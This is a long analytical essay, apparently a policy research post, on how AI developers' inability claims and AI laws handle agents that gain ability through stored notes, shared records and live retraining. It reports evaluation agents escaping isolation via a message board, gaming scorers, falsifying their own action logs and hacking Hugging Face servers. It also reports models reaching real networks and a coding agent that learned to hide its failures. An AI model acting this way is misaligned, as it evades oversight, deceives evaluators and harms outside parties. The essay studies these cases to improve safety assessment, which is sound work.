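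The GitHub submission also affected other systems. It contained a new training technique, and several contestants read it before OpenAI withdrew it. Six successive records cite the submission, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the contest. Opus 4.7 used a method that another company's model had posted publicly to help reach that result. There was no matching run without the method, so the size of the gain is unknown. Still, a developer describing an agent's possible stored states should include what the agent could copy from stronger systems, as well as what it could work out alone.

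### The July attack on Hugging Face

Agents also used one another's discoveries in July 2026, when OpenAI ran cybersecurity evaluations with tens of thousands of agents in parallel. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

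OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared internal system. By 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer and searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the research model was comparable in scale to Sol and that the models had reduced safeguards.

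The message board served many agents at once in the way that the notes file and skill library serve the payroll agent. The agent that started the board passed its findings to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer skipped an inspection that the first agent had already done. The newcomer later coordinated hundreds of agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Agents also shared tools. Some worked out how to falsify parts of the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators studied eventually used these techniques.

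On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server. Another reproduced the result and posted it on the board, so the other agents could use the method without the luck or skill needed to discover it. Hundreds switched to the attack, including over 90% of the agents active on the board at the time.

#### One model or a group with a shared record

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One reason is that an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't study how the scorer handles the submission. In a group, one agent can submit and arrange for information to reach the others. Several agents did this at the risk of failing their own tasks. Testing a single agent, even for a very long time, wouldn't reveal an ability that depends on other agents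 still running after it stops.

So the ability probably belonged to the group with its shared record, and an inability claim therefore has to cover the fleet's largest common store as part of the system. This is a judgement from transcripts, and the number of agents alone could explain some of the success. If 1,200 isolated agents each had a 0.1% chance of making a particular breakthrough, the chance that at least one would make it is about 70%. The board would then have contributed by letting the other 1,199 use it.

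Separating the two effects would require running the same number of agents with the same tasks and budgets but no way to communicate. A partial comparison may already exist, because most of the agents in the July evaluations never joined the board. But OpenAI selected the transcripts for the investigators by looking for contact with the board or signs of the intrusion. The groups would also differ in other ways, since agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for help.

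Shortly before the attack, OpenAI accidentally reset the agents' earlier message board. On 6 July it replaced the shared system with a fresh copy, which it says erased every message. The first of the new runs that the investigators studied began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Agents were leaving messages again within 20 hours, and the main board appeared six hours after that. Less than three days later, the group was running its own code on Hugging Face's servers. A developer who relies on wiping stored state therefore has to find every place where agents can leave text, and keep wiping them all. This group needed only about three days to build its shared record, which is a small part of a six-month deployment window.

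The evaluation scores would not have shown any of this. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* relays OpenAI's report that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but OpenAI says their efforts did not improve their scores. The agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check their methods, and spent days trying to disguise them.

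Much of the incident came from the agents' behaviour and opportunity. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months earlier and concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. They also had budgets that lasted for days and a shared system that OpenAI had not secured. OpenAI argues in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe, but this is an argument about control, because detection would not change what the group was able to do.

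Anthropic's incidents from the same summer offer less evidence of new ability. In three cases, Claude models gained access to real computer systems because an outside evaluator's environment mistakenly had internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour. The models may have interpreted evidence of a real network in a way that let them keep treating it as a simulation, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. The incidents show increased opportunity and bad behaviour, but no sign that the models became more capable during use.

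Anthropic also tested how further training can produce such behaviour. It trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, or could have. In simulations, the trained model attacked systems outside its sandbox, while the version from before this training did not misbehave to the same degree. This matters for judging products that keep training on live use, because a badly designed reward can change what a model tends to do.

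### Products that retrain on their users

In January 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* described the weights of frontier models as frozen after release. But Cursor, which makes a code editor, was already retraining models on its users' reactions, much like the fictional CodeBot in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post.

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. Showing a suggestion therefore earns a positive reward on average only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version before it can train the next. In 2025, releasing a version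 and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The higher rate is at least partly due to a change in behaviour, because a model can raise its acceptance rate by withholding suggestions that are likely to be rejected.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is closer to the payroll example because it edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. In August,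 Cursor still said it shipped an improved version several times a day.

Named releases are much rarer than new versions. Cursor introduced Composer 2.5 on 18 May, 53 days after the March post. At one version every five hours, that was enough time for about 250 versions, and the payroll agent's six months would be enough for more than 860.

An inability claim needs a test for improvement at dangerous work, which neither of Cursor's posts describes. A regression test checks for a decline at useful work. Comparing each version only with the previous one would also miss slow growth. For example, if each update multiplied an agent's success rate on the ten-step attack by 1.005, no affordable test would detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.1005%, but the rate would reach the 1% threshold after 462 updates, or 96 days.

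A/B tests of Composer gave different versions to different groups of users. With the improved version, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These measures can't show whether that version was better at programming or at guessing what users wanted, and they don't cover dangerous tasks.

Live training also taught Composer two habits that would make its failures misleading. Cursor had been discarding training examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing a broken command when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor corrected the rewards in both cases. Before then, a tester who gave Composer a hard task might have recorded a failure without finding out whether the model could do it.

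Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory sells a platform that retrains openly available models on feedback from customers' applications. Its clients include Harvey, which uses it to teach models contract analysis. The company that changes the weights may therefore not be the one that wrote the original safety case. Either the original developer would have to cover such changes in its inability claim, or the customer would have to make a new claim.

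### What outsiders could not check

OpenAI asked the outside researchers in the Hugging Face investigation to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The formal scope began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from the later week. The agents had begun using message boards in May, and ITWeb reports that their activity inside OpenAI's systems continued until 19 July. The study therefore largely left out how the shared record developed before and after that week.

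OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it, and they note one redaction about how the main model was trained. They took no payment and consider the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* objected to the terms and asked for editorial independence and the level of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident.

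More data from the same week wouldn't settle the question of ability. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including whether and how the agents collaborated, but none covered what the agents could do without the board. The investigators had no access to the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers, so they couldn't give one copy the board's files and another copy nothing, as was done in the experiments with stateful and reset runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR would want from a fuller inquiry, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. The answer to that would explain the change in behaviour better than it would explain any change in ability.

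The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse them. They warn that Sol's summaries may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were, which matters for the judgement that the group outperformed any single agent. Most transcripts also had small gaps.

Records of uneventful use are harder to interpret. Anthropic admits that, before the July incidents, it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. If nobody reports an incident, the agents may have been unable to cause one, may not have tried, or may have caused one in a run whose transcript nobody read.

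For most agents in commercial use, outsiders can't see any of the stored state. The Hugging Face investigators could at least obtain the message board, where they identified about 6,000 files and decoded 4,489, though they ran or inspected far fewer. The payroll agent's notes sit beside the company's source code and may contain passwords, so the company has good reason not to share them. The developer has the attack tests and the specialists to run them, but those specialists would need the 60 scripts that the company holds.

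## What developers' risk reports and AI laws cover, and for how long

The payroll agent's notes are private, so outsiders must rely on what its developer publishes to judge whether its inability claim still holds. How much a published report helps them in March depends on what the developer assessed, how long the conclusion should last, and what the reassessment triggers are. A reassessment trigger is a change, named in advance, that makes existing evidence insufficient until someone has checked it again.

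Developers write most of these documents under their own policies, and laws in the European Union, California and New York add duties. Nearly all of them call for a new assessment only when the model changes, so a growing skill library is easy to miss.

### Anthropic's six-month clock

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force from May 2025 until February 2026. It required Anthropic to assess a model thoroughly once the model became "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a full assessment. A model met this threshold after either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation, including better prompts and agent programs. Effective compute expresses an improvement in test results as the extra training compute that would have produced it. Anthropic counted progress in fine-tuning and elicitation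 in calendar time because it had no way to measure how much the improvements added.

The rule applied to existing models as well as new ones, so a model whose weights had not changed could become due for a new test because people had learned to make it do more. In the notation used earlier, the policy allowed for a change in H while M stayed the same.

The full assessment also required Anthropic to show that the model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold without surprising advances in techniques available to a moderately resourced group. Testers had to use a version of the model without safety training that might hide an ability, and to consider the fine-tuning, agent programs and expert prompts that a realistic attacker would have. They also had to forecast, informally, how much the results would improve before the next round of testing. Anthropic left a safety margin in case someone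 stole the model or modified it through one of the company's fine-tuning products in the months after the test, though it admitted that such effects were very difficult to estimate. If it couldn't show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

This is close to a period claim of about six months, but it has no ε and does not mention what an agent stores for itself. If the payroll agent's developer had followed the same rule, it would have had to repeat the December tests in June, when the deployment was ending. The new tests would have used the latest prompts and agent programs but would not have needed to include the company's 60 scripts.

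The length of the testing interval had little to do with how fast agents improve. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that it originally tested every three months, finished one round three days late, and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. Anthropic also found in that review that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the earlier policy's safety buffer, a sixfold increase in scale. It could not predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. Six months was reasonable for doing the tests properly, but nobody had shown that a result stays valid for that long.

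### Periodic reports in place of retests

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. Under the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the main document is a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months whether or not it has released a model. Each report describes Anthropic's models and actions as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It must include every publicly deployed model and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in an earlier report.

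If Anthropic publishes a risk report 30 days after its coverage date and replaces it six months later, the report's information is about seven months old by then. The August 2026 report used the full 30 days. It was published on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Under the policy, the next report is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027.

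Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis if it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, is such an analysis and covers a single model, Claude Mythos Preview.

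Both triggers concern a new or newly assessed model. The requirements for Risk Reports no longer include the rule that made an existing model due for retesting after six months of better elicitation. A report must give each model's evaluations and their results, but the policy doesn't limit how old those results may be. If customers' agents became much more capable by saving skills, Anthropic could describe this in the next report as other relevant evidence, and might well do so, but neither trigger would require it to report this sooner.

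The promises about the future mostly concern safeguards. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it commits to keep its practice in line with the description, or to track and report noteworthy departures. It does not promise that a model's ability will stay at the level the report gives. The safeguard commitment is useful for a safety case that argues from control, but an inability claim needs a commitment about the model's ability.

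One of the danger thresholds does involve time. Anthropic will treat its models as having automated AI research if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. It measures the doubling against the fastest pace it observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. This would capture gains from notes, skills and agent programs as well as from better weights, because it measures what the whole research operation produces. But it would detect the ability only after it had affected Anthropic's own progress.

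Anthropic argued that its conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also held for future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This resembles a state claim, except that it covers a set of possible models instead of a set of possible notes files. The same approach could work for stored state if a developer described which notes and skills its evidence covers.

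### A whole company, but one model at a time

Anthropic published the first report under the new system, its *Risk Report* (2026), in February. It describes the report as an assessment of its activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use. Anthropic rated the risk as very low for automated research, very low but not negligible for sabotage and for known chemical and biological weapons, and low with substantial uncertainty for novel weapons.

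The evidence about ability is narrower than that description suggests. For automated research and novel weapons, Anthropic focused on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. It judged Opus 4.6 far from able to fully automate the work needed for research in key domains, and not yet able to help well-resourced groups produce novel weapons. These inability claims are about a named model, and none of the capability findings in the report's summary mentions memory between sessions, saved skills or learning during use. The report has a section on constraints that limit how complex plans propagate, but Anthropic places it among the safeguards against sabotage.

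Accounts of the August report suggest the same approach. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes two internal models, one of which, Model 2, Anthropic considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. These figures compare the models with one another, but don't show how any of them would score after several months of accumulating notes on the research it was helping with.

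thezvi also points out that the section on misalignment covers risk only from present models, though it includes ways in which they might corrupt future ones. He would like such reports to project future risk as well. In practice, then, Anthropic reassesses often but makes each assessment about a date.

### A three-month question with a 50% answer

Part of the February report did look ahead. Most of Anthropic's tests for automated research had become too easy to show differences between strong models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and agent program. The answer is a limited period claim, with fixed weights, a changing H and a window of three months.

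METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found significant problems with it. The most reassuring answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People who put the chance at 40% and at one in a million would have chosen the same answer, so even a unanimous result would have established a tolerance no tighter than ε = 0.5. If the true chance were 40% in each three-month period, it would reach 64% over the six months that can separate two Risk Reports.

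Five of the 16 gave other answers at first, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR thought that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the results, though it had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed them hard. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted as a "no" one person who never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct this. The other 15 ended up below 50%.

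More broadly, METR doubted, based on its earlier experiments, that people judge AI's effect on their own work accurately. It was especially sceptical that they could judge the upper limit of a model they had barely used. It also argued that ruling out full automation isn't enough, because research could still speed up dramatically if AI carried out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. So the developer might prove that C is below d but have set d too high.

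METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use covers more than any test of a bare model, because it comes from deployed systems, with whatever agent programs and stored notes their users had built up. But a lack of reports is weak evidence about rare events, and it applies only to the months that have already passed.

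METR began reviewing the section on 6 March and published its review on 8 May. Its conclusions apply only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Mythos Preview had arrived a month before publication. Anthropic had announced the survey results by 10 February, so the three months in the survey question were also nearly over, if not already past, when the review came out. METR asked for larger surveys with an option below 1%, and for leading indicators such as algorithmic efficiency over time. Such indicators would suit a period claim better than a repeat of the survey, because they can show change between reports.

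METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is unusually clear about its period. The front page gives an assessment window from 16 February to 16 March. These dates cover the collection of evidence, not the deployment of the agents.

### Why Anthropic revised its February rating

In August, Anthropic raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from very low to low, although the models had not changed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had discovered that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, mostly through outside vendors, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the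 logging of flagged conversations.

Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had typed during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but now considers it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere.

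The failure was one of control, so it could not have falsified an inability claim, but its lesson about scope applies to such claims too. Anthropic had set out to assess all its activities but left out the feedback platforms because it had not thought of them as a source of risk. A developer who makes a claim about everything an agent stores can make the same mistake, as OpenAI did in July when its agents found a shared system where they could leave messages.

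The gap closed in April, but the corrected rating did not come out until August. The policy's current triggers would not have required an earlier correction, because they depend on new models and not on the discovery that an old assessment was wrong.

The August report also raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and attributed the change to uncertainty. Its labels are too imprecise to support much calculation. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ai.rud.is says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but the February report's summary rated that risk "very low", while its body, as METR quotes it, used "low".

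A bigger obstacle to comparing the two reports is that one of the thresholds changed between them. In May, Anthropic revised its definition of the ability to help produce novel weapons. According to The Next Web, the threshold changed from the ability to "significantly help" the relevant groups to the ability to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may provide significant uplift to such groups but judged that they did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic could therefore still make the inability claim partly because d had changed.

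There may be good reasons for the new definition, which describes the feared scenario more exactly. thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes relax a threshold, but wants them to have a much stronger reason for doing so, especially when a decision is pending. He now expects developers to change thresholds that a model crosses harmlessly, and to act on obvious dangers even when a model is still below the threshold. That may lead to sensible decisions, but an outsider needs a fixed threshold to work out whether a claim made in January is still true in June.

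### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has a broader list of triggers. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and to agentic systems that substantially advance what AI can do, including important ones that only OpenAI uses. OpenAI must also reassess when a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding significant new features, means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. A small update that produces an unexpectedly large gain in capability is also a trigger.

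Switching on persistent memory could qualify as a significant new feature, but the memory's later growth probably wouldn't, because OpenAI makes no further change to the product. In the framework, OpenAI correctly treats any one-time attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, and commits to following improvements in elicitation. However, it does not set a date when a test result expires.

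Google DeepMind's policy changed in much the same way as Anthropic's. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The September 2025 version has no such numbers. The company assesses the first external release of a new frontier model, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

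DeepMind builds in a margin by setting the alert threshold on its early-warning tests low enough to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next tests. During testing, it also gives models agent programs and other aids, to approximate the systems people will build with them. To choose an alert threshold for the payroll agent, someone would have to know how much four good scripts can add to its abilities between two tests, and the published experiments on memory don't show that for dangerous tasks.

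### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems built for particular uses. The makers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the general-purpose rules by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to write a Model Report for the EU's AI Office before placing such a model on the market.

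The report must explain why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and under which reasonably foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. Those conditions are in effect triggers for reassessment. Signatories must also leave a safety margin that accounts for possible capability improvements after the assessment and weak elicitation during it. The chapter requires what a period claim needs more directly than any other document discussed here, but it gives no formula for the size of the margin.

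A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. The chapter's examples include changes in capability through further training, more tools or more computing power per answer, and changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems. If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before offering the changed model. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed or a stronger one will replace it within a month.

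On this wording, the payroll agent's library could require an update, because it changes how a system uses the model and the change might be material. But the library sits on a customer's computers, so the developer may never have reasonable grounds to believe anything about it. A developer could also point to identical weights and skip the six-monthly report under the exception for an unchanged model. Whether that would be right depends on whether "the model" includes what its users' agents have stored, and the ordinary meaning of the word suggests that it doesn't.

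In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a company that changes the weights of someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of a new model if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. The payroll agent's 60 scripts took no training compute, so they would not meet this threshold.

### Learning systems under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to whole systems, not models. They cover uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and safety components in critical infrastructure, so they usually wouldn't apply to an ordinary coding agent. But they contain the most explicit treatment of learning after release.

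Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification under Article 43(4) if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. US regulators have a comparable arrangement for planned changes to medical devices.

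The Act's allowance for planned changes refers to changes in the system *and its performance*, and one of its recitals adds that the provider must have assessed them at the time. Writing that "the agent will save useful scripts" is therefore not enough to make every later script a planned change. To meet the requirement, the provider would have to describe the set of stored states, S, and show how well or badly the system could perform within it, which is a state claim. If the system left S, the provider could no longer rely on the allowance and would have to ask whether the change affected compliance.

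Article 15(4) also mentions systems that continue to learn, but it addresses the narrower problem of biased outputs feeding back into the system's later inputs. Providers must reduce this risk. The browsing agent that saved a bad formula for distances and kept retrieving it is a rough example, but a script that correctly lists outdated services is not, because nothing is wrong with its output.

When an outside body certifies a high-risk system, Article 44 limits the certificate to four or five years, depending on the type of system, renewable after a reassessment. That is far longer than any of the windows discussed for AI agents. The provider must also monitor the system throughout its life, so the certificate isn't the only protection, but monitoring is again a form of control.

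### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

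California's law requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to require a new report, but it does not define a substantial modification. Developers must review the framework at least once a year. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, unless they arrange another schedule. New York modelled its amended RAISE Act on California's law and also ties disclosure to new or substantially modified frontier models.

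Continual learning does not necessarily make such laws unworkable. A developer could define substantial modification in its published framework to include a new memory system, or a set rise in the scores of agents with long histories, and Californian law would then require it to follow that framework. But the law does not specify which earlier version to compare against, so a developer that compared each version only with the previous one, rather than with the last one that had a full report, could miss slow drift.

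If the payroll company's agent has fixed weights, neither the company's engineers nor the developer has modified the model. A court might still count an agent with a large skill library as "a version of an existing frontier model", but that would stretch the wording.

The last column of the table shows how each document applies to an agent whose notes and skills grow while its weights and agent program stay the same. For the laws, it gives the most natural reading of the text, but regulators and courts may read it differently.

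| Document | What the developer assesses | Period | What forces a new assessment | If only notes and skills grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy of May 2025 | Each model, with the prompts and agent programs an attacker could use | About six months, with some headroom | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of better fine-tuning and elicitation | A retest falls due by date, but without customers' stored state |
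| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | The company's models and safeguards on a coverage date | No forward period; a new report every three to six months | A significantly more capable or riskier model | Nothing before the next report |
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | Frontier models and major agentic systems | No fixed period | A new model, a large gain, or a significant change in deployment | Probably nothing after the memory feature is launched |
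| Google DeepMind, framework of September 2025 | Frontier models, tested with agent programs | No fixed period; alert thresholds leave a margin | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance in a later version | Probably nothing |
| EU Code of Practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Reasonable grounds to think the justification no longer holds | An update, if the developer learns of a material change |
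| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The whole system, for its intended purpose | Up to four or five years where there is a certificate | A substantial modification | Nothing if the provider planned and assessed the change; otherwise it depends on compliance |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Frontier models | No end date for a model's report | A new or substantially modified model | Probably nothing, unless the developer's framework includes it |

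## How medical devices, nuclear plants and aviation software keep approvals valid

Most AI policies and laws call for a new assessment only when the model changes. Regulators in older industries have had to approve things they knew would change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise medical software together with a list of future changes to it. Nuclear regulators decide whether an ageing plant may keep running. Aviation authorities enforce rules on when a change to a software tool or its environment requires a new approval.

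### Approving changes before they happen

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with retraining, this could mean a new application for every version. Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

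FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan include a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment. The current version (2025) keeps the same three parts.

In the description, the manufacturer lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, all within the device's original intended use. The manufacturer should also state how often it expects to update the device and whether people or software will implement the updates. If copies in different hospitals will change differently, it should explain which local conditions justify this.

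The modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. If a change fails the tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the cause, it records the failure and does not release the change. The tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which makes it harder for many small changes to add up unnoticed.

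US law uses a similar fixed baseline when another manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to a device with a plan. The manufacturer must compare its product with the device as the FDA authorised it, before any changes under the plan.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer considers the benefits and risks of each change separately, then how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. A review of an agent's skill library would also need to assess how the skills work in combination.

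The plan is binding once the FDA authorises it. If a manufacturer departs from it, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded under US law, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

### Four permitted changes to a heart-scan program

Caption Health makes software that uses ultrasound video to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The FDA had already cleared the software, and in February 2023 it authorised a version whose only new feature was a change control plan. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software*, the plan allows the company to train the model on more data, add new ultrasound views, optimise how the software runs its core algorithms, and make it faster.

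A new version must meet several acceptance criteria. One is that its typical error against cardiologists' estimates, measured as a root mean square, must be within 9.2 percentage points across all views. The cleared version had an error of 7.21 points in a test on 186 patient studies from three US hospitals and universities. A later version could meet this criterion and still be noticeably less accurate than the original, so the comparison with the original device matters.

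The plan also limits how many times Caption Health may use the same test data for the same purpose and requires a minimum share of new data in the test sets. If a company keeps testing versions on the same patients and releasing the best, it will gradually select versions that suit those patients. AI developers face the same problem when they reuse a set of proxy tasks.

Caption Health trains and locks each version before release, so the software doesn't learn while hospitals use it. The company intends to have only one version in use in the United States. When it releases a new one, it notifies every customer, asks them to upgrade and follows up until they have.

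In June 2026, the FDA wrote the conditions for this type of software into federal regulations. *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (Federal Register, 2026) identifies two risks that come from the plan itself. A planned change could make the software's output inaccurate, or users could misunderstand a change and treat a patient wrongly. To address the second risk, manufacturers must give users a version history and a summary of current performance. The payroll company's engineers have nothing like this for their agent, whose abilities in March may differ from those they were told about in January.

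### A change control plan for the payroll agent

The payroll agent's developer could write a similar plan. The description might allow up to 100 scripts for maintaining the company's software and rule out changes to the agent program. Each month, under the protocol, testers would attach the whole library to a copy of the agent, run the individual steps of the attack, and compare the results with December's and the previous month's. If the EU AI Act's allowance for changes fixed in advance applied to the agent, this plan would give the developer much of what it needs to justify relying on it.

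Testing changes before they take effect is harder. Caption Health can do this because it decides when to release a version, whereas the payroll agent can save a script in the morning and use it in the afternoon. The developer could hold new scripts back until the next monthly test, which would turn the agent's learning into a series of ordinary releases. It would then always know which library it had tested, but the engineers would wait up to a month to benefit from anything the agent learned.

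The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, although it recognises that automatic changes are more complex and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for them. In slides on generative AI devices, it adds that it may require a plan for monitoring performance after release. But Caption Health's device is a precedent only for changes that a company makes and tests itself.

Medical criteria also differ from an inability claim because they set a minimum level of performance, while an inability claim needs a maximum. The claim concerns an ability that the developer never intended to improve, so the planned modifications wouldn't include improvements to it. The FDA partly addresses this in its guidance by asking manufacturers to retest specifications that a change might affect, even if the change isn't aimed at them. For the payroll agent, success at the attack steps would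 have to be one of those specifications from the start.

### Renewing the approval of an ageing plant

In many countries, including the UK and France, the operator of a nuclear plant reviews its whole safety case, usually every ten years. The operator checks the plant's actual condition, considers what it and other operators have learned from experience, and compares the plant with current safety standards as well as those in force when it was built. It then has to justify running the plant until the next review, often by making improvements. Because the review covers the whole plant, it can reveal the combined effect of many small changes that each seemed acceptable when the operator made them.

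The United States relies more on licences with an end date. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can renew a licence for 20 years at a time, and most US reactors are now running beyond their first 40 years. When an operator applies for renewal, some of the plant's safety calculations need special attention because they were based on a fixed operating life. The NRC calls these *time-limited aging analyses*.

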